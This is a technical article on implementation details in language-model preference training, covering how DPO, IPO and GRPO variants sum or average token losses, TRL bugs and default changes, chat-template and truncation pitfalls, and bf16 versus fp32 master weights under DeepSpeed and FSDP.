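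$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The IPO loss is zero when a pair's gap equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises on either side, so IPO narrows the gap if it exceeds that target. The target is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and higher when $\beta$ is smaller. KTO normally needs no pairs because each answer is labeled separately as desirable or undesirable, but Hugging Face used a paired version.

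### The comparison and the correction

The recipe for the experiments, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, covers two models with 7 billion parameters each. Hugging Face trained OpenHermes-2.5 on OpenOrca data, and the fine-tuned starting model of its Zephyr chatbot on the UltraFeedback dataset. For each model and each of the three losses, a script started ten runs at the same learning rate, with $\beta$ set to 0.01 and to every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9, for a total of 60 runs. The benchmark was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers on a scale up to 10.

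In a copy of early DPO code posted by the GitHub user Tony363 (2023), an option called `average_log_prob` controls whether the function for an answer's log-probability returns a sum or an average. The option is off by default, so the function returns the sum, which is the correct quantity for DPO. Any loss that a programmer later adds to the same trainer also uses the sum unless the programmer changes the option.

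IPO first appeared in TRL 0.7.5, according to Hugging Face's release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*. The notes for version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, list a corrected IPO loss and mention "consistent results" in new experiments. The affected releases are therefore 0.7.5 to 0.7.10.

Neither set of notes gives benchmark scores, so they do not establish how far the correction moved IPO in the ranking. *RLHF and alternatives* (2024), a series from the data-labeling software company Argilla, summarized the comparison that March, saying that IPO did well with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes. It also warned that, because of a discrepancy in TRL, readers had to use the library's development version for IPO. Small changes in rank would be weak evidence anyway, because Hugging Face's script ran each setting only once and, as Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes in discussing Zephyr's own tuning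 runs, people often attribute small MT-Bench differences to noise.

### Why answer length matters more to IPO than to DPO

Suppose both answers in one preference pair have 50 tokens, and both answers in another have 500. Relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of every token in the preferred answers by 0.025 and lowered that of every token in the rejected answers by the same amount. The gap per token is then 0.05 in both pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5.

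| | 50-token pair | 500-token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Summed gap | 2.5 | 25 |
| Next update to the summed gap | widens it | narrows it |
| Gap per token at the summed target | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Averaged gap | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Next update to the averaged gap | widens it | widens it |
| Gap per token at the averaged target | 5 | 5 |

The policy has learned the two preferences equally well per token, and the averaged loss treats both pairs alike. Under the summed loss, the short pair is 2.5 below the target and the long pair is 20 above it. The slope of a squared loss is proportional to the distance from the target, so it is eight times as steep for the long pair. It also pushes the policy the wrong way on that pair, making the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one. On a dataset of mostly long answers, the summed loss keeps the policy very close to the reference model.

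The two answers in a pair can also differ in length. If one has 50 tokens and the other 500, and every token's log-probability changes by the same amount, the longer answer contributes ten elevenths of the gap when the log-probabilities are summed and half when they are averaged.

DPO also sums log-probabilities, but with milder consequences. In the same example, its margins are 0.25 for the short pair and 2.5 for the long pair, which give gradient weights of 0.44 and 0.08. The long pair gets less weight, but DPO has no target to overshoot, so the update favors the preferred answer in both pairs.

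DPO uses a sum because its derivation concerns the probabilities of whole answers, so developers who want an average have to deliberately change the original loss. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, defines a set of length-normalized losses that includes a version of DPO. The developers trained the models with a combination of two of these losses.

### What the IPO paper left open

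The IPO formula also contains whole-answer probabilities, so the argument for summing in DPO seems to apply to IPO as well. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) point out that the IPO paper did not discuss whether to sum or average. Its experiments used only bandits, toy problems in which each choice is a single action with no tokens to add or average. Grinsztajn and colleagues also mention TRL's averaging as an example of code that differs from the published method. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, the IPO paper's first author, is one of those colleagues.

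Others have read the paper both ways. An earlier version of Hugging Face's documentation describes the IPO loss as averaged "as per the paper", and *TPO Trainer*, the page for a different trainer in TRL, specifies length-normalized log-probabilities for IPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) classifies IPO as a method without length normalization and tests it that way. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also writes IPO with whole-answer probabilities, and says its results should carry over to DPO to some extent. Two papers that report IPO results may therefore have used different losses.

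Grinsztajn and colleagues worked out which problem the averaged loss solves. They replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. They then solve the usual problem, a high reward with a KL penalty, for these new probabilities and convert the solution back. Rearranging their result gives the best policy as

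$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{|y|\,\left(r(x,y)/\beta \,-\, c(x)\right)},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the solution behind standard DPO, two answers with the same reward gain the same factor over the reference model, whatever their lengths. Here the factor applies once per token. A long answer with a good reward gains more than a short one with the same reward, and a long answer with a poor reward loses more.

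Averaging therefore changes the objective rather than calculating the same one more accurately. Hugging Face treated the sum as a bug, which is fair if the developers had meant to average. But the correction departed from the printed formula, which the original code had followed literally.

### How much of the difference tuning can remove

Grinsztajn and colleagues also compared summed and averaged forms of DPO and IPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on the TL;DR summarization data, trying five values of $\beta$ for each. A reward model labeled the training pairs and also graded the results.

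| Loss | Best $\beta$, summed | Best $\beta$, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

For both losses, the best $\beta$ was 30 times as large with averaging as with summing. The two best IPO settings correspond to target gaps of 50 for the whole answer and about 1.7 per token, which are equivalent for a 30-token answer. The models' summaries were mostly 35 to 70 tokens long, which is close to 30 given that neighboring values of $\beta$ in the test differed by a factor of about three. Most of the shift in $\beta$ therefore probably comes from measuring the gap per token instead of per answer.

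With $\beta$ tuned separately for each version, all four ended at similar rewards. The averaged versions improved more slowly at first and then briefly scored higher. Over the first one and a half passes through the data, they earned more reward for summaries of the same length. All four versions sometimes produced summaries that trailed off into endless punctuation, and by the end the averaged ones did so more often. TL;DR summaries are short and fairly uniform in length, so we can infer little from this experiment about datasets that mix one-line replies with long essays, where no single $\beta$ can make the summed loss equivalent to the averaged one.

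The result suggests why Hugging Face's search over $\beta$ might not have found a good setting for the summed loss. Suppose both answers in a chat pair have 300 tokens. The ten values of $\beta$ in the search set targets between 50 and 0.56. As totals over 300 tokens, these come to between 0.17 and 0.002 per token. The target that worked best on summaries, 1.7 per token, would require a total of about 500 and so a $\beta$ of about 0.001, a tenth of the smallest value in the search. The best target for chat data may well be different, but a range of $\beta$ that suits the averaged loss can miss every useful setting for the summed loss.

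### Low scores for IPO in later work

IPO also ranked near the bottom in some later comparisons. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained a Zephyr starting model on UltraFeedback, much as Hugging Face had done. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 6.75, KTO 6.65, CPO (a loss that needs no reference model) 6.40 and IPO 6.18. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning and started from the pretrained model, IPO fell to 3.11 and DPO to 4.92, while KTO and CPO stayed above 6.

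The ranking alone does not show that the faulty TRL releases caused these scores. The same fine-tuned models scored 59.87 for IPO and 59.88 for DPO on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, so IPO was not weak everywhere. A poor choice of $\beta$ could also produce a low MT-Bench score under either version of the loss. Saeidi and colleagues print the IPO formula with whole-answer probabilities, but their code may have computed something different. Determining whether the faulty releases were responsible would require the TRL version or the training code.

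### Gradient accumulation

The choice between sums and averages comes up again when software combines the losses of many answers. If a batch is too large for a GPU, the software can split it into micro-batches and add up their gradients before the optimizer changes any weights. Engineers assume that this procedure, called gradient accumulation, gives the same update as processing the whole batch at once. That assumption fails if the software averages the loss over tokens separately in each micro-batch.

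Suppose that one micro-batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all 1,000 tokens is

$$\frac{100 \times 2.0 + 900 \times 1.0}{1000} = 1.1.$$

Averaging the two averages gives $(2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5$. Each token in the first micro-batch then has nine times the influence of a token in the second, only because the first micro-batch has fewer tokens.

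The problem became widely known in October 2024 through a post by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found it in the supervised fine-tuning code of three open-source training libraries, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. The paper traces the mistake to code written for pretraining, where engineers pack text into sequences of equal length. Every micro-batch then has the same number of tokens, and the average of the averages is correct. Fine-tuning examples vary in length, so the mistake affects almost every training step. The same distortion occurs across GPUs when each one averages its own tokens first.

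To correct the error, the software has to add up the losses and the token counts across all micro-batches and GPUs, then divide only once. In the paper's experiments, this improved results measurably, but less than fixing a separate bug in the optimizer did. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) lists the error among common pitfalls and reports that it has kept reappearing after developers patched it.

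The error leaves standard DPO's own training stage largely unaffected. DPO's loss has one value per pair rather than per token, so micro-batches with equal numbers of pairs correctly get equal weight. The error can still affect DPO through supervised fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model is both the starting policy and the reference.

This is clearly a bug, unlike the change to IPO. It makes the loss depend on the micro-batch size and the number of GPUs, which researchers choose to fit the available memory. Two groups with identical data, hyperparameters and total batch size would minimize different losses if their GPUs had different amounts of memory.

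### Answers or tokens in GRPO

In the extreme case of one answer per micro-batch, the faulty calculation gives every answer the same weight, whatever its length. GRPO follows that rule by design, according to the documentation of a training library, Swift's *Loss Types*. If $S_i$ is the sum of the token losses in answer $i$ and $T_i$ is the answer's length in tokens, the loss over $N$ answers is

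$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{S_1}{T_1} + \frac{S_2}{T_2} + \dots + \frac{S_N}{T_N}\right).$$

Two later variants of GRPO deliberately adopted the other two rules from Lambert's example with 5- and 10-token answers. DAPO averages over all the tokens in a batch, and Dr. GRPO divides each answer's total by a fixed maximum length.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the argument for GRPO's original rule is that developers care about outcomes, not individual tokens. An answer to a math problem is right or wrong as a whole, so each answer should arguably count once. The objection to this rule concerns wrong answers. Suppose the policy writes two, one of 300 tokens and one of 3,000, with the same negative advantage. The table shows how strongly each rule penalizes each token when the maximum length is 3,000.

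| Rule | Token in the 300-token answer | Token in the 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (per answer) | 1/600 | 1/6,000 |
| DAPO (per token) | 1/3,300 | 1/3,300 |
| Dr. GRPO (fixed length) | 1/6,000 | 1/6,000 |

GRPO's rule penalizes each token in the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token in the short one, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty for a mistake by writing more. For correct answers, the rule instead favors short ones, because their tokens each receive a larger reward. DAPO and Dr. GRPO remove this difference between tokens, but the long answer then has ten times the total influence of the short one.

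These rules are different objectives, not bugs. A researcher can define each one without mentioning the hardware and defend it as a view about what should count equally. The names are less reliable guides to what someone ran. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, but the experiments in *ENIGMA* (2025) kept that division while using TRL's Dr. GRPO loss setting.

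DAPO's rule is also easier to implement incorrectly than Dr. GRPO's. DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which a single GPU can't compute without communicating with the others. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so the pieces of a split batch add up to the right total even if the GPUs don't exchange token counts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists settings for reproducing Dr. GRPO that place one answer at a time on each GPU. If a library applied DAPO's rule in that setup but divided each GPU's loss by that GPU's own token count, it would be training with GRPO's original per-answer average.

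## Chat templates, special tokens and truncation

Every rule for summing or averaging token losses applies to a list of tokens that has already been set. For chat data, the chat template supplies much of that list, including special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that mark events such as the end of a speaker's turn. Models learn to respond to these markers during fine-tuning.

### One conversation under two templates

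The table shows the full token sequence for the sky example from Hugging Face's documentation and its preferred answer. One column uses the Llama 3 template and the other uses ChatML, the format the Qwen models' templates are based on, without a system message. Dots separate the tokens.

| Part | Llama 3 | ChatML | In the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | beginning-of-sequence token | nothing | no |
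| Label for the user | label-opening marker · user · label-closing marker · double newline | turn-opening marker · user · newline | no |
| Question | What · color · is · the · sky · ? | What · color · is · the · sky · ? | no |
| End of the question | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token · newline | no |
| Label for the model | label-opening marker · assistant · label-closing marker · double newline | turn-opening marker · assistant · newline | no |
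| Answer | It · is · blue · . | It · is · blue · . | yes |
| End of the answer | end-of-turn token | end-of-turn token · newline | yes |

The conversation takes 21 tokens with Llama 3 and 20 with ChatML. DPO sums the log-probabilities of the last five tokens for Llama 3 and the last six for ChatML, or five if the code omits the final newline. The rejected answer, "It is green.", differs from the preferred one by one token.

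Templates can differ even within a model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares four sizes of one family before and after reinforcement learning. The template for the two larger sizes adds an empty reasoning section before the answer, while the template for the two smaller sizes does not. As a result, the answer cue is 14 tokens long for the larger models and 10 for the smaller ones. The researchers kept each model's own template because the larger models' template would have shown the smaller models markers that their instruction tuning never used. Each before-and-after comparison is sound, but any comparison between small and large models also includes a change of template.

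### A doubled beginning-of-sequence token

The Llama 3 template writes a beginning-of-sequence token into the text, and the Llama 3 tokenizer adds another by default, so applying the template and then tokenizing the text produces two. ChatML has no such token, so it avoids the duplication.

In DPO training, the extra token does little damage to the margin $u$. It sits in the prompt, outside the loss, so it can change an answer's log-probability only by changing the context. The policy and the reference model see the same context, so most of the effect cancels. The risk is that the evaluation program will later supply one token where training supplied two, or the reverse.

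The evidence that a doubled token matters is anecdotal. After an update to the Llama 3 tokenizer, developers sometimes found two of these tokens in prompts that they ran through vLLM, a text-generation program. They warned that benchmark scores could change but published no scores with and without the extra token. The error is easy to catch by converting every prompt to tokens and back to text, as the negotiation researchers did before evaluating a model. If the token is doubled, the returned text has one more copy of it than the original.

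### The token that ends an answer

Base models and their chat versions often stop on different tokens. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the declared stop tokens for several model families. The Qwen3 base models declare only an end-of-text token, while the chat versions also declare an end-of-turn token. Llama 3.2's base models declare one stop token, and its chat models declare three.

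Yang and colleagues studied what this does in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. The training signal for a token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The student was a 1.7B Qwen3 base model, and the teacher was a 4B chat model. Early in training, the student ended its answers with the end-of-text token, which it gave a probability of about 0.8 at that point. The teacher gave more probability to the end-of-turn token, which the student gave only about $10^{-11}$. If the teacher gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001, the signal is $\log(0.001/0.8) \approx -6.7$, a strong penalty for stopping in the right place. If the teacher's total probability of stopping is 0.9, summing over the stopping tokens for both models instead gives $\log(0.9/0.8) \approx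 0.12$, a slight reward.

During training, the student's probability for its own stopping token fell to nearly zero. Many answers ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens, often repeating themselves after the correct result. Setting the generator to stop at either token hardly helped, because the student almost never produced the teacher's. Three corrections that reconciled the stopping-token probabilities kept answers much closer to the teacher's length. One of them, adding up the probabilities of equivalent stopping tokens, also worked with Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The configuration files of the Gemma base and chat models list the same stopping tokens, but the models tend to use different ones, so comparing the files would not have revealed the problem. A mismatch is only one cause of excessive length, since in a further experiment with K2-Horizon, answers grew long again late in training even after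 the student had started using the teacher's token.

DPO has no teacher, so this penalty does not arise, but DPO is also a poor way to teach a model how to stop. For each pair, its gradient raises the probability of the end-of-turn token after the preferred answer and lowers it after the rejected one. If the model's internal state is similar at both endings, the two changes largely cancel. A base model that gives the token a probability of $10^{-11}$ therefore needs to learn to produce it in supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

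For the same reason, leaving the end token out of both answers removes little direct signal from DPO, although the stopping habit from fine-tuning can then drift unchecked. Leaving it out of only one answer is worse because nothing offsets the other answer's effect on stopping. Every pair then encourages stopping if only the preferred answers have the token, and discourages it if only the rejected answers do. This mismatch can happen when preferred and rejected answers come from different sources, or when the software truncates long answers. A mask that hides padding can also hide the end token, as in the reproduction of OpenAI's RLHF work.

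### Where the prompt stops

DPO code has to identify which token begins the answer. It can tokenize the prompt and answer separately and join the results, or tokenize the whole text and count off the prompt's length in tokens. The two methods can give different results because tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it.

Hugging Face's plain-text example puts the space at the start of the answer, with "The sky is" as the prompt and " blue." as the answer. If a dataset instead puts the space at the end of the prompt, the prompt tokenized by itself has four tokens: "The", " sky", " is" and a lone space. The joined sentence has five: "The", " sky", " is", " blue" and the period. Code that masks the first four tokens as prompt therefore also masks " blue" in the preferred answer and " green" in the rejected one. Only the period remains in the loss for either answer, so the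 pair no longer directly trains the choice between blue and green.

Tokenizing the parts separately keeps the whole answer in the loss, but it trains the model on a separate space token followed by "blue", a sequence that is rare in ordinary text. Both answers contain the separate space token, so much of its effect on the margin cancels. With either tokenization, the policy and the reference model receive the same tokens, and the first loss value is still 0.693.

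Chat templates prevent most boundary errors because ordinary text cannot merge with a special token. Newlines are an exception. ChatML puts a newline between the model's label and its answer, and if the answer also starts with a newline, the Qwen tokenizer merges the two newlines into one token. This error may affect only one answer in a pair, in which case it does not cancel out. Its frequency depends on the dataset and can be measured before training by counting the pairs in which tokenizing the prompt and answer separately gives different tokens from tokenizing them together.

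### How much the template changes scores

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open set of models and training recipes, compared five chat templates in supervised fine-tuning of a Llama 3.0 model. The average benchmark scores were 53.0, 52.9, 52.8, 52.6 and 51.6, with Llama 3's own template last. The best template replaced the newline after each of the model's answers with an end-of-text token, but *Tulu 3* adopted the third-best, which simply removed the newline, to avoid inconsistent generation in later stages of training.

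The five templates' scores span 1.4 points. Five random seeds for the final 8B model scored between 59.8 and 60.1, while three seeds at 70B scored between 70.0 and 72.6. Given the spread of the 8B seeds, the Llama 3 template was probably worse, but little can be concluded from the order of the other four. At 70B, a 1.4-point difference could easily be due to the seed. Each model also learned its template during fine-tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of choosing a different template, not of using one the model wasn't trained on.

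Mismatches can have much larger effects. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models before any reinforcement learning. They used four prompt formats: a template from DeepSeek's R1 work, which describes a conversation and asks for reasoning inside tags; a Qwen template, which uses turn markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning; the bare question; and a conventional prompt with four worked examples. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

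| Starting model | R1 template | Qwen template | Bare question | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9 | 24.2 | 33.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 | 23.8 |

With the same weights, the 7B model's score ranged from 0.0 to 38.2. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the format closest to their training data. The R1 template, however, made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer a question instead of continuing it as text. No single template is therefore neutral across model families.

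The choice of template also changes how much improvement is credited to reinforcement learning. A 7B model that improved from 0.0 to 38.2 with the R1 template would seem to have learned a great deal, but it would only have recovered the untrained model's score on bare questions. With the Qwen template, the first 11.7 points of improvement would also be recovery. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it. "Destroy" may be too strong, because a model can also score low when it reasons correctly but fails to finish or to give its answer in a form that the grader recognizes. Some of the improvement also goes beyond recovery, since their 7B run with the Qwen template reached 43.3 percent on the AIME 2024 competition problems, well above the starting model's score with any of the four prompts.

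Evaluation code can also introduce a mismatch after training. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared accuracy with and without the chat template on 200 math questions, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually substantially. The earlier work that the paper tried to reproduce had applied the template to three models but not to a fourth, Llama 3.2 3B, so its comparisons between models also included a difference in prompting.

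None of these experiments used DPO. A DPO run usually starts from a fine-tuned model and changes it less than long reinforcement learning does, so a template mismatch might matter less than it did in the Qwen results. It could still hide part of the benefit of training if a user trains on plain text and an evaluator applies the chat template.

### Truncating a pair

Truncation removes part of the training text, and the damage depends on which end the software cuts. With TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer combined, three pairs would lose the parts listed below. The counts include the template's tokens.

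| Pair | Keep the start | Keep the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 700, preferred 500, rejected 200 | preferred answer loses its last 176 tokens | preferred answer's copy of the prompt loses its first 176 tokens |
| Prompt 1,100, preferred 300, rejected 100 | both answers disappear | the two copies of the prompt lose their first 376 and 176 tokens |
| Prompt 50, preferred 1,500, rejected 400 | preferred answer loses its last 526 tokens | preferred answer loses the whole prompt and its own first 476 tokens |

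Keeping the start preserves the question and the opening of the answer. But in the pairs with 700- and 50-token prompts, the preferred answer loses its end-of-turn token while the rejected answer keeps it. Training then discourages the model from stopping after the rejected answer without encouraging it to stop after the preferred one. *Tulu 3* notes that human and model judges commonly favor longer answers, so truncation is likely to affect preferred answers more often. Many such pairs could make a model's answers too long.

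For the pair with the 1,100-token prompt, truncation that keeps the start of the sequence removes both answers. Every log-probability sum is then zero, so the pair's loss stays at 0.693 and its gradient is zero. If 8 pairs in a batch of 64 are like this, they add 0.087 to the average loss, and training cannot reduce that amount.

Keeping the end of each sequence preserves both answers in that pair but leaves them with different prompts. The two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms then no longer cancel, and the loss ignores their difference. For the 1,500-token answer, the model computes the probability of the last two thirds with no prompt in its context.

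A bug in TRL 0.16.0 (March 2025) made keeping the end of a sequence worse, because the code padded the sequences in a batch to equal length before truncating them. For example, if a 100-token prompt has a preferred answer of 50 tokens and a rejected answer of 1,400, the code pads the preferred sequence from 150 to 1,500 tokens, and keeping the last 1,024 leaves only padding. The preferred answer's log-probability is then zero under both models, so training on the pair only pushes down the rejected answer's probability. The user jdebaer reported the bug in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs* after noticing that some logged averages had no valid value. This is a single user's report, and it doesn't include measurements of the trained model. TRL's current documentation includes an instruction to truncate before padding, which avoids the error.

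### When TRL changed its default

TRL's truncation default changed from keeping the end to keeping the start in early 2026, most likely with version 0.29.0. Hugging Face's documentation from shortly before that version gives the old default. The release history in von Werra's *trl 1.0.0* (2026) dates version 0.29.0 to February 25 and version 1.0.0 to March 30. The upgrade guide, *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1*, does not list truncation among the defaults that changed in version 1, and it places most structural changes in 0.29. The date is an inference from these documents, none of which explains the change.

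In March 2026, the maintainer albertvillanova proposed deleting the `truncation_mode` option to simplify the code, in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*. Another maintainer, Quentin Gallouédec, supported the idea after checking other libraries, where keeping the end of an overlong sequence was rarely the default and often unavailable. He did not compare trained models or check the research literature. The maintainers kept the setting because they might later add a mode that drops overlong pairs, but by version 1.10 Hugging Face had deprecated keeping the end and planned to remove it in version 2.

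Gallouédec's survey shows how differently libraries can treat the same pair. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and the pair with the 1,500-token preferred answer, TRL now trains on the first 974 tokens of that answer, without its ending. OpenRLHF truncates the text and replaces the last remaining token with an end token, which rewards the model for stopping partway through an answer. Axolotl drops the pair, which avoids both distortions but removes long answers from the dataset. If a paper reports only the dataset and the limit, readers can't tell which of these methods it used.

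Upgrading TRL could change which pairs contribute to training, as well as which end of a sequence is cut. The older documentation lists a separate default limit of 512 tokens for the prompt, which Hugging Face scheduled for removal in version 0.29.0. With that limit, the pair with the 1,100-token prompt would have kept both answers in full, since 512 and 300 tokens fit within 1,024. Under the new defaults, the pair contributes nothing to training. Hugging Face recommends filtering out overlong prompts beforehand, but someone who reruns an old script has no obvious reason to do so. In *TRL v1.0*, Hugging Face acknowledges that changing a default in TRL could immediately cause problems in projects built on it, such as Unsloth and Axolotl.

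## Sharding: DeepSpeed, FSDP and tensor parallelism

Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the bf16 weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the fp32 master weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, more than many data-center GPUs hold, so engineers shard the model, which means splitting it across several GPUs.

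### What each scheme splits

In plain data parallelism, every GPU keeps a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the batch and averages its gradients with those of the other GPUs. Microsoft's DeepSpeed library removes the duplicate copies with the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO). According to Hugging Face's *DeepSpeed*, ZeRO splits the optimizer's state across GPUs at stage 1, adds the gradients at stage 2 and adds the weights at stage 3. PyTorch has its own version, Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). Hugging Face's *FSDP vs DeepSpeed* matches FSDP's full-sharding setting to ZeRO stage 3.

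At stage 3, each GPU permanently stores only a slice of every layer. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs send one another their slices. Each GPU then computes with the complete layer and discards the slices it received. Tensor parallelism also splits the matrix products, so each GPU multiplies by only its own part of a weight matrix, and the GPUs combine their results.

The choice of sharding method can change the trained model, though it would not in exact arithmetic. DeepSpeed and FSDP keep weights in different precisions by default, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on how its terms are grouped.

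### One script, two loss curves

*From DeepSpeed to FSDP and Back Again* (Hugging Face, 2024) describes how a team at IBM Research noticed the difference in precision when it ran the same training pipeline under DeepSpeed and FSDP. The team loaded the base version of Mistral-7B in bf16 and trained it on four GPUs. The loss converged well under DeepSpeed but did not fall under FSDP.

The engineers guessed that FSDP needed a learning rate scaled by the number of GPUs. They multiplied the rate by four, and the loss fell as they had hoped. But at an unscaled rate of 0.00001, FSDP and DeepSpeed gave similar losses and gradient norms, so the number of GPUs could not explain the earlier difference between them.

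The cause was in DeepSpeed's code, which converts the weights to fp32 before the optimizer uses them, whatever format the user loaded. FSDP kept the loaded format, so Adam was adding its steps to bf16 weights, and bf16 rounds away any step smaller than half the gap between neighboring values. Raising the learning rate was the wrong remedy, but it seemed to work because a rate four times as large produces steps that register on weights four times as large. A learning rate chosen this way would have been tuned to compensate for the rounding.

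Version 0.30.0 of Accelerate, the Hugging Face library that lets one script run under either system, fixed this by converting the weights to fp32 under FSDP too. It does so only if the user turns on mixed precision, in which the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers and the optimizer uses fp32. Otherwise, FSDP still trains entirely in the format the weights were loaded in.

### The fix that had no effect in FSDP2

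PyTorch later rewrote FSDP as FSDP2, where Accelerate's conversion to fp32 had no effect. *Cast model to uniform dtype before fully_shard* (roycho96, 2026) explains that the code assigned the fp32 weights to a temporary variable and never put them back into the model. Users who loaded a bf16 model and turned on mixed precision therefore had no fp32 master weights.

The bug came to light by accident, while roycho96 was trying to fix a crash in models that mixed number formats. roycho96 first proposed converting every weight to the 16-bit format. A maintainer asked where the 32-bit weights would then be, and roycho96 realized that the proposal would have removed them. Hugging Face merged the corrected version on April 23, 2026. Four days later, it fixed a side effect that made training hang in one loading mode, because one GPU sent 16-bit weights to others that were set up to receive 32-bit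 ones.

NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel library had a similar fault in its own versions of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. The draft fix *fp32 master weights for custom MoE models under FSDP2* (zpqiu, April 2026) traced the fault to several places where the code converted weights to bf16 even if the user had asked for fp32. This slowed convergence at low learning rates. With the fix, the validation loss in supervised fine-tuning tracked that of two implementations that kept fp32 master weights.

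DeepSpeed's optimizer precision is no longer fixed either. PyTorch's *Enhancing multimodal training and memory efficiency with DeepSpeed* describes an option that keeps the master weights, gradients and running averages in bf16, so readers can't tell which precision a paper used from the library's name alone.

### Why DPO is more exposed than ordinary fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning often uses learning rates of 0.00001 or 0.00002, while DPO commonly uses about 0.0000005. The table applies the half-spacing rule to weights stored only in bf16, assuming each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate. The last column also assumes the weights follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.015, which is within the range Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

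| Learning rate | Weights that one step can change | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | smaller than 0.00024 | 0.9% |
| 0.000001 | smaller than 0.00049 | 1.8% |
| 0.00001 | smaller than 0.0039 | 14% |
| 0.00002 | smaller than 0.0078 | 27% |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, about one weight in seven can still change, which may be why the Mistral curves looked alike at that rate. Fewer than one in a hundred can change at DPO's usual learning rate. The estimate agrees with Shiromani's count for a small Qwen model.

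Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) includes a small test of the same effect in reinforcement learning. The test used GRPO to train a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to give the shortest possible answers. With fp32 weights and bf16 computation, training succeeded at a learning rate of 0.000001. With bf16 weights, it failed at that rate and succeeded at 0.00001. The generator used bf16 in all three runs, so the precision of the stored weights probably caused the failure.

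NVIDIA's *Mixed-Precision Training* warns that PyTorch's AdamW stores Adam's running averages in the same format as the weights, so bf16 can round away small updates to them too. The average of squared gradients is the more vulnerable of the two. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it can shrink by at most 0.1 percent per step, but half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is always at least 0.19 percent of the value, so each decrease rounds back to the old value. The average can rise after an unusually large gradient but never fall, which makes every later step for that weight too small. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it can fall by up to 5 percent per step, which is enough to change the bf16 value.

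LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices. DPO runs that use it are safe only if those matrices are in fp32. In NVIDIA's library, the matrices default to the frozen model's number format, and the library's warning about bf16 weights doesn't appear in most LoRA runs.

### What fp32 master weights cost

The table shows the bytes per parameter for the main alternatives, before sharding and without the intermediate results of the forward pass.

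| Arrangement | Weight | Gradient | Extra for master weight | Running averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 weights, bf16 computation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| bf16 weights and separate fp32 masters | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| bf16 weights and 16-bit remainders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| The same with bf16 running averages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| bf16 throughout | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library has an option to store only the remainder of each fp32 master weight, which is the 16 bits that the bf16 weight lacks. The bf16 weight and the remainder together reconstruct the fp32 value, so the master weight takes only 2 extra bytes.

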